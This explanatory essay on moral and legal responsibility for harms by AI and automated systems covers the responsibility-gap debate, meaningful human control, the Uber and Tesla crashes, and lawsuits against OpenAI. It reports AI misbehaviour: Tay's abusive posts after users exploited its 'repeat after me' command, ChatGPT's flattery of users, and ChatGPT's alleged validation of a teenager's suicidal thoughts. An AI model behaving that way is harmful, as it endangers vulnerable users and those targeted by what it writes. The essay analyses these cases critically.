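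A company can test whether its own overseers are a safeguard. It can give them practice cases with known errors and count how many errors they correct and how many right answers they spoil, which gives c and s in the formula. Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Researchers seldom include the machine alone in their comparisons. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis*, or about 9 per cent, included it, and without it nobody can tell whether the person improves on the machine. Until a company has tested its overseers together with the machine, it should assume that some of the machine's errors will get past them.

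## Who is responsible for an outcome nobody designed

When a hybrid system harms someone in a way nobody designed, people still want to know who is to blame. Each user may have done very little, the overseer may have had no real chance to catch the error, and the company may truthfully say it never expected the harm. A responsibility gap occurs when someone is harmed but nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame.

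Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, introduced the idea in 2004. John Danaher, a lecturer in Galway, calls Matthias's paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023), but researchers now debate it widely.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other objects. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operating instructions, which nobody needs to write down for a candle, describe what the object will do and so give the user control over it. If it does something else, he loses that control and responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

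A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write instructions that say what it will do. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee what it does as a result of what it has learned in use.
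3. The machine itself isn't the kind of thing anyone can blame.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programmers have gradually lost control. The author of an ordinary program writes every line and can find and correct any mistake, but the designer of a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network also learns in use, the test results soon go out of date, and the machine has to make some mistakes to improve. Control passes from the programmer to the machine's surroundings, which include its users.

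One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait.

Matthias largely takes the third premise for granted. Porter (2021) supports it in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, arguing that today's systems have enough agency to cause serious harm but too little to bear moral responsibility. Microsoft took Tay offline, for example, but few people would call that a punishment. Porter thinks a future machine might bear a small share of responsibility if it learned to act out of real concern for others.

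Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law can make a company pay for harm even if nobody deserves blame, so his argument applies most directly to moral responsibility.

### What people add to the problem

The people around Matthias's machines are harmless. Office workers change the lift's behaviour just by attending a conference. But Tay's users included many people who were trying to corrupt it.

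*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that large organisations can create responsibility gaps even without machine learning, which theorists call "the problem of many hands". A self-driving car involves even more parties: the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose trips supply data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each may have a reasonable excuse.

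Suppose a chatbot starts using a slur after receiving ten messages that contain it, and fifty users each send one such message. No single message is enough to cause the result. Each user can also truthfully say that the chatbot would have used the slur without his message, because the other forty-nine were enough.

This excuse is weak if the fifty planned it together, since each of them intended the outcome he was helping to cause. It is stronger if they were strangers who happened to quote the slur while complaining about it. The chatbot might behave the same way in both cases, so we can't tell who is to blame from its behaviour alone.

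Malicious users can therefore make a responsibility gap less likely. They make the machine harder to predict, which supports Matthias's second premise, but they also intend the harm and do something to cause it.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Much of the argument depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. A drunk driver can't know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, but if he does hit someone, we blame him because he knew the kind of harm he could cause.

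Miller and colleagues apply this reasoning to Tay. In their view, developers who release learning software to the public take on "an additional burden of care", because they know they can't predict how it will behave. Miller and colleagues adapt a legal maxim to say that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". In 2008 they had argued that such ignorance is an ethical lapse, and that buyers, trainers and anyone else who puts the software to use share that lapse.

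Miller and colleagues write that Microsoft should have anticipated that Tay might behave in ways it did not anticipate. Taken literally, this goes too far, because any learning machine might do that, and so the standard can't be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The developer has to be able to foresee something specific enough to act on. An engineer could act on a warning that people on Twitter will try to make Tay post racist abuse, but not on a warning that Tay may do something unexpected.

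The lift passes this test too. Its manufacturer could not know which executive would be left waiting, but it could know that a system designed to reduce average waiting times would sometimes make one person wait much longer. People can set limits on a machine's behaviour without controlling what it learns within those limits, and the manufacturer could have done so by adding a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes.

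In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this sort. He writes that even if we know that 97 per cent of lifts perform within 1 per cent of the best possible, a given lift may still make an error. But a company that installs 1,000 such lifts can expect about 30 to do worse, which is enough to justify considering the five-minute rule.

Matthias makes a larger concession in another footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. It is hardly a different point for the stranded executive, since much of his complaint would be about the decision to sell the lift. The lack of a safer system is a better defence, but it depends on how much people need the machine. It may work for a diagnostic program in a hospital with no pathologist,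 but it is weak for Tay, which nobody needed.

Porter builds this into a theory of delegation. When people hand a task to a machine, the harm it does is attributable to them, even if they could not control or foresee that harm at the time. This applies to whoever puts the machine to work and to those who designed and approved it. They are also to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the machine's purpose didn't justify the risk they imposed on others.

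Porter imagines a care home whose lifting robot, developed with specialists in ageing, adapts to each resident. An unusual request and the noise of a lawnmower together make it wrench a man's shoulders. On Porter's account, the injury is attributable to the manager and the developers, but they may not deserve blame if they took proper care and the robots do enough good. This deals with most of the responsibility gap, though Matthias could fairly say that some of it remains, because a man is in pain and nobody is to blame. Porter could answer that the same is true of many accidents, and that people still owe the injured man an explanation and help.

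### More than one kind of responsibility

That answer holds only if blame is just one form of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms, and a gap can arise in each.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | A car crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from a program |
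| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | An agency relies on a private company's program that outsiders can't easily examine |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Engineers think only about a product's technical benefits |

If Matthias's argument succeeds, it shows a gap only in culpability. People who couldn't have foreseen a harm can still explain what happened and work to prevent it from happening again.

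The other gaps can also have causes that have little to do with learning machines. For example, a gap in moral accountability arose because Microsoft never told the public what weakness Tay's attackers had exploited. The company evidently knew, since Peter Lee wrote that his team was working on "the specific vulnerability".

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think gaps in culpability matter in their own right. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Victims may also look for a scapegoat. A fine or an insurance scheme could deal with the first two problems without blaming anyone, but it would do less for a victim who wants to hear another person admit to wronging them.

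### Doubts about whether the gap exists

Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, ask whether the debate is about an old problem in a new form, and attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to advanced machines.

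People do change whom they hold responsible, as they did when they began to hold companies responsible as well as individuals. But Matthias is worried about justice, and a new practice can be unjust. A society could easily come to blame the nearest engineer for whatever a learning machine does, and Matthias would say that this closes the responsibility gap by treating the engineer unfairly. Answering him requires showing that the engineer had enough control and foresight, or that fair blame requires less control and foresight than he thinks.

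Another objection is that systems with many contributors usually have too many responsible people rather than too few. In Tay's case, the attackers, engineers, managers and platform all did something open to criticism. The difficulty is deciding what each should answer for.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that we should sometimes welcome them. The argument is most plausible where every option does serious harm. A doctor who has to decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator might reasonably be glad to leave the decision to a machine. A company that releases a chatbot for entertainment cannot use this argument, since it could have chosen not to release the chatbot.

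Matthias himself now seems to worry instead about holding the powerful to account. According to The Irish Times, he said in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich, "who can afford to ignore every rule". In such cases we may know who is responsible but be unable to make them answer for it.

### Meaningful human control

Another response is to design systems so that somebody can fairly be held responsible for what the systems do. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) explains two conditions for it from earlier work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven.

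Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the moral reasons that the relevant people have in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not the humidity. A car that slows near a school because children may run into the road tracks a reason that its driver and the public share.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and the moral significance of those effects. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules doesn't qualify.

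Neither condition requires a person to steer the machine from moment to moment, so a machine that acts by itself can meet both. Giving a person a stop button may not be enough to meet them.

Tay's "repeat after me" command did exactly what the attackers wanted, which raises the question of whose reasons a system should track. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise that designers have to decide who the relevant people are. For Tay, they surely included the people it might insult, such as the game designer Zoe Quinn, and Tay did not respond to her reasons for wanting to be left alone. The tracing condition is harder to judge because it requires someone who understood both the software and harassment on Twitter. Microsoft had engineers who understood the software, and plenty of people understood the harassment, but nobody outside the company knows whether it had anyone who understood both.

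If it didn't, there is nobody we can trace Tay's behaviour to. The two conditions cover how to avoid such a gap, but not who is to blame for it or what to do once there is one. The natural answer is that whoever released the system should have made sure somebody understood it.

Critics have also called meaningful human control ill-defined and of little practical use to designers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues respond by proposing four properties that engineers can aim for:

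- The system has explicit limits on the situations it may operate in, including moral limits.
- Its people and machines have compatible pictures of what is going on.
- Each person's responsibility matches his or her ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect the machine's actions to people who know that they are responsible.

The third is especially useful for judging overseers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine an automated car whose driver must stay alert throughout the trip. The manufacturer advertises how well the car drives itself, and the car never checks whether she is paying attention. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for long, so it would be unfair to hold her fully responsible for missing an alert.

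### Responsibility shared across a network

The philosopher Luciano Floridi starts from the whole network of contributors instead of looking for one responsible person. As Miller, Grodzinsky and Wolf summarise his view, most individual actions are morally neutral, though many lean slightly towards good or evil, so much depends on how a system combines them. A well-designed system adds up the slightly good actions and isolates the slightly bad ones. Their paper *When AI Moves Downstream* explains that Floridi later shifted the question from what developers intend to how their combined actions affect other people. On this view, people can share responsibility for a harm even if none of them is individually at fault.

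This describes ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 quite well. The users who pressed the thumbs-up button did nothing wrong, but their ratings may have contributed to the flattery. Saying that they share responsibility mainly means that they belong to an arrangement that somebody should change, and OpenAI could change it far more easily than they could.

The theory fits Tay less well, because Tay's attackers meant to do harm. If we ignore intentions, a person who organised the attack and a person who asked Tay for a horoscope differ only in how much they affected the result. This could let culprits escape blame by being treated like the other contributors. A defender of Floridi can reply that shared responsibility adds to ordinary blame rather than replacing it. That seems right, but it means we need to identify the culprits first.

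Grodzinsky and colleagues try to limit how widely responsibility is shared by looking at the kind of software involved. Someone who writes a compiler, a general tool that turns code into a working program, bears little responsibility for the programs other people make with it. A developer of DNA-matching software bears more responsibility for its later uses, because the data are sensitive and the purpose is specific.

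Grodzinsky and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Goetze's idea of "vicarious responsibility", in which a developer feels ashamed of what the software did and answers for it without being to blame, much as a parent might for a child. They accept this for some cases but warn developers not to use it as a general excuse. For example, a person who writes a program for secretly taking over pacemakers is directly to blame if someone else uses it to kill. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that the company felt "awful" after ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Altman attributed the problem to a bug in an open-source library, and they read his statement as expressing regret without accepting responsibility.

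Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take the network view further. They discuss a boy they call Noah, whose case they assembled from current observations. Noah washes his hands compulsively. He tries a wristband that measures signs of stress and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use the techniques he learned in therapy. His therapists depend on data processing that they only partly understand. His family learns from the alerts which situations upset him. If they began to avoid those situations, his anxiety would get worse, though nobody intended it.

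Kropp and Renner call this joint action of people and machines "co-agency", and conclude that we can't assign responsibility to separate people or devices. But they also write that we could not identify culpable irresponsibility without attributing responsibility, and that certain actors authorise the use of AI, and the AI is not one of them. These points limit their conclusion. Noah, his family, his therapists and the wristband may well produce a result together that none of them could alone, but they don't all have the same duties. A therapist who never asked how the family was using the alerts would have failed to do a specific part of her job.

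### Who was responsible for Tay

People who watched Tay's failure disagreed about who or what had acted. Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions in the 1,000 tweets they studied. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive machine that reflected society or had been ruined by millennials. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the killer machines of science fiction. Neff and Nagy did not report how common each reaction was, and they chose tweets that commented on Tay's behaviour, so the sample is weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

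Both reactions tend to leave out the company. If Tay revealed human nature, or if machines are escaping our control, nobody at Microsoft made a mistake. Neff and Nagy find neither explanation satisfying and propose "symbiotic agency", in which people act through a technology while the technology shapes what they can do. This describes well how a user and a chatbot produce an abusive post together, but it doesn't give us a way to judge either the user or the company.

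Other observers blamed Microsoft. Quinn wrote that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Caroline Sinders, another critic quoted by Neff and Nagy, argued that a bot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist. She also argued that releasing such a bot on Twitter was a large oversight, given the network's history of harassment.

It helps to consider the posts, the vulnerability and the failure to prevent the harm separately, because different people answer for each.

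The users who typed abuse after "repeat after me" are to blame for the posts that resulted. They knew what Tay would write and had complete control over it, so there is no responsibility gap. Responsibility for posts that nobody dictated is harder to assign because it depends on how Tay produced them. If its denial of the Holocaust was a stored message from an attacker, that attacker is partly to blame, even though he couldn't know who would receive it. If it came from data that Microsoft had failed to clean properly, the attackers may have had nothing to do with it. Microsoft shares responsibility in every case because Tay was its product and posted from an account it ran.

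Microsoft alone was responsible for the vulnerability, which the attackers exploited but did not create. How much blame the company deserves depends on how hard the weakness was to find, and a command that lets strangers dictate what a company says is not an obscure flaw. Lee called missing it "a critical oversight". A weakness would be easier to excuse if it appeared only as the system learned, after careful tests against hostile users.

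Microsoft also had the most power to prevent the harm. It chose the network and the scale of the release, and it could have checked posts before they appeared. Miller and colleagues add that a university review board would probably have rejected Tay as an experiment, because proper research uses volunteers in a controlled setting. They make a similar point about a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry. The Tesla's driver had agreed to try the technology, but the lorry's driver had not, just as Quinn had not agreed to take part in Microsoft's experiment.

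Twitter's responsibility is more limited. It ran a network where harassment was a known problem, and it could suspend accounts, so it bears some responsibility for the conditions that made the attack easy and attractive. It is unclear whether Twitter could reasonably have stopped this attack within sixteen hours.

None of these judgements reduces the others. If a caretaker leaves a building unlocked and a burglar robs it, the burglar is fully to blame for the theft and the caretaker is fully to blame for leaving the door open. Unlike the shares of a bill for damages, blame doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent. Microsoft could therefore condemn the attackers and accept responsibility in the same statement without contradicting itself.

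Microsoft accepted fairly narrow responsibility. Lee took full responsibility for "not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which covers the failure of foresight but not the decision to release Tay to the whole of Twitter at once. He also wrote that the company could not fully predict how people would misuse its systems without learning from mistakes. This claim is close to Matthias's second premise, but it is a poor excuse, because a company that knows it will make mistakes it can't predict has a strong reason to make them where they will do little harm.

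Tay is therefore much further from a responsibility gap than it first appears. A real gap would need a harm that no user intended and that a careful company could not have expected, even in general terms. Such cases probably exist, but each public failure makes it harder for a company to say it could not have expected the next one. No user was obviously to blame for Zo's remark about the Quran, but after Tay, Microsoft could hardly say it had no idea a chatbot might do such a thing.

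## Where blame and liability fall in practice

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, but a court awarding damages has to divide a fixed sum, and a prosecutor has to decide whom to charge. The person closest to the machine is usually the easiest to identify, even if they had little control over what it did.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system failure over which they had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to help protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

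Elish studied several well-known accidents and how the press covered them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel seemed to show it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but the design of the panel and the automation made those mistakes more likely.

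An operator can end up with the blame without anyone planning it. She is easy to identify and acted just before the accident, whereas the design decisions may have been made years earlier by many people. But the term doesn't fit everyone who is blamed for an accident involving a machine. If an operator had plenty of control and failed to use it, it is fair to blame her, though others may deserve blame as well.

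### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the software, the driver and the company. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the automated system was active and the driver had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes.

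Smart Cities Dive reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing how it classified her, including as "vehicle" and "other", so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Between first detecting her and that point, the car had travelled more than 80 metres at roughly 43 miles an hour.

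Even then the car did not brake at once. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's system was driving, and Uber relied on the driver to step in.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch both the road and the driving system. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

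Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous. Fortune reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and that its testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is accurate, it suggests that engineers could have fixed the fault before the crash.

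Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

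Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so the failure was not beyond her control. But Uber had asked one person to watch a machine that seldom needed her, which people do badly, and had removed the second driver who might have made up for her inattention. Her conviction seems fair taken by itself, but the case resembles a moral crumple zone because she alone faced criminal charges, although several of Uber's decisions had contributed to the death. Prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is much easier with a driver watching a video than with a company where different managers made each decision.

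### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

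In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It valued the losses at about $129 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that sum. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

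The jury thus ordered Tesla to pay $243 million for a crash in which it found the driver, McGee, twice as much at fault as Tesla. Although the payment makes the verdict look like the opposite of a moral crumple zone, McGee still received the larger part of the blame, and the compensation follows the division of fault exactly. About 82 per cent of the total is punitive damages, which the jury could set without regard to McGee's share because they depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved.

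Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. According to 凤凰网, they argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law sets this limit. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be just under $130 million, reducing the total to about $170 million. If the court instead compared the punitive award with the whole $129 million loss, the award would already be within the limit.

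The appeal also concerns who caused the crash. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Angulo and the estate of Benavides reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The jury's figures are not final, because on 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to cancel the verdict, blaming the crash on the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

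Both sides could be right about McGee. A driver who wrongly believes his car will stop at red lights has less reason to watch for them, and a company that encouraged the belief has contributed to his inattention. But reaching for a phone on the floor at 62 miles an hour is reckless, even if the driver trusts the car.

The two crashes had different legal outcomes partly because different people brought the cases. In Arizona, prosecutors were looking for someone who had committed a crime. In Florida, Angulo and Benavides's family wanted compensation and had good reason to pursue a company that could pay it. The Arizona crash fits the same pattern, since Vasquez took the public blame and got a criminal record while Uber paid a private settlement.

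### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

The victims of both crashes were bystanders, but in many chatbot lawsuits the injured person was the user, so the company can argue that the user contributed to the harm.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, but under strict liability a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. According to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

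In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that the harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use. The company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

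The terms of use help OpenAI less than they appear to, because the misuse defence depends mainly on what the company could predict rather than what it demanded of users. A company that bans a particular use has evidently thought of it, so the ban makes it harder to call that use unforeseeable. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show that some safeguard was working. They may also help the family, who can ask why the conversations continued after the software had responded to signs of danger so many times.

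No jury has yet considered these arguments. On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI for joint management and suspended all of them until a new judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These orders do not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

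### What American courts have to decide

Product liability traditionally covers products, not services, so OpenAI has a strong interest in how courts classify ChatGPT. In the grouped cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made a similar argument in a federal court in Florida in October 2026, against suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

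The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about the company's chatbot, and lawyers disagree about what the court decided. The National Law Review writes that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and the parties settled before it reached the merits.

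Classifying a chatbot by its design features also helps plaintiffs with two other obstacles: Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from many claims over what other people post, and the First Amendment, which protects speech. According to Mondaq, courts in the social media cases have distinguished claims about third-party content from claims about a platform's own design choices and warnings. Plaintiffs now make the second kind of claim about chatbots, pointing to their memory, their human-like manner and features meant to keep people talking. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots because they harm people mainly through what they write.

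If product law applies, the plaintiffs must show a defect. The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts recognise a second test, under which the company may have to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks. Both sides can then compare alternative designs. A chatbot that ended every conversation mentioning death would be safer for some people but would cut off others, including the bereaved, much as Zo's keyword block cut off people who mentioned their religion.

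In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. It would be difficult to say this about a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot. The plaintiffs could point to OpenAI's admission that many people asked ChatGPT for personal advice, and OpenAI could answer that this use had become common too recently for it to prepare.

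The plaintiffs must also show that the defect caused the harm. This means asking what would have happened if Adam had used a safer chatbot, which nobody can test directly. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though they recognise exceptions. A plaintiff who has the full record of the conversations can at least show how the user's messages changed over time, which would be hard to reconstruct if the user had been talking to a friend.

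Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions about her. Their estates sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed both cases to continue, reasoning that whether the chatbot's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Because Adams was not a user, OpenAI can hardly accuse her of misusing ChatGPT, though it can blame her son.

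When a user harms somebody else, the company can also deny that it had a duty to prevent the harm. In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. In November 2026, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it rejects a comparison with psychotherapists, who may have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows her few patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, but that difference matters much less once a company's own staff have noticed a particular person.

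An injured user's own fault can reduce the damages even if it doesn't defeat the claim. If a jury values a loss at $10 million and puts 30 per cent of the fault on the user, he or his family would normally receive at most $7 million. Courts usually judge a child by the care one can expect at that age, so the same conduct would count less against a 16-year-old than against an adult.

Some claims fail because the law does not cover the kind of harm alleged. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling company had caused addiction, because product liability under New York law requires physical injury, as Mondaq explains. A person in New York who becomes dependent on a chatbot, or loses a marriage over its advice, could face the same obstacle.

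### The European Union's new rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 settles some of these questions in advance. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a state is late, injured people there must rely on its older law, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. Courts must still interpret the older law in line with the directive as far as they can.

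The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example. But the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A company could therefore argue that a chatbot's harmful answer was only information, and the injured person could reply that the claim concerns the software that produced it. This resembles the American dispute over content and design, though OpenAI's argument that it supplies a service would be much weaker in Europe.

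A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Under the preamble, this includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children. A European McGee or Raine would have a good argument that the maker should have planned for someone like him.

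Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, this closes much of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias, because the injured person has to prove a defect but doesn't have to prove that anyone foresaw it. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates it still controls, as the maker of a chatbot usually does. It may still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict that defence.

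The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could be nearly impossible without access to the software. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

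Under the directive, if a defect and a third party together cause the damage, the company owes the whole amount and can try to recover part of it from the third party. If the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability. The table applies these rules to the Tesla jury's figures, leaving out punitive damages. In each row the loss is $129 million and the company bears 33 per cent of the fault.

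| Who bears the other 67 per cent | Rule | What the maker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver | Florida | About $43 million |
| Another driver | EU directive | $129 million, some of which it may recover from the driver |
| The injured person | EU directive | Possibly nothing, depending on the court and national law |

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination, insult or loss of reputation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove that harm by an AI system was somebody's fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant who suspects that a program rejected her because of her nationality must therefore rely on other laws.

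### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to a hospital or employer that uses a system as well as to the company that built it.

AB 316 blocks only this defence. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. OpenAI's main arguments against the Raines would survive, because OpenAI blames the user and not an independent machine. The law may make more difference in cases where no person behaved badly, such as when a robot that has adapted in an unusual way injures someone. Even then, the company could make much the same argument by claiming that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

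### Who is hard to reach

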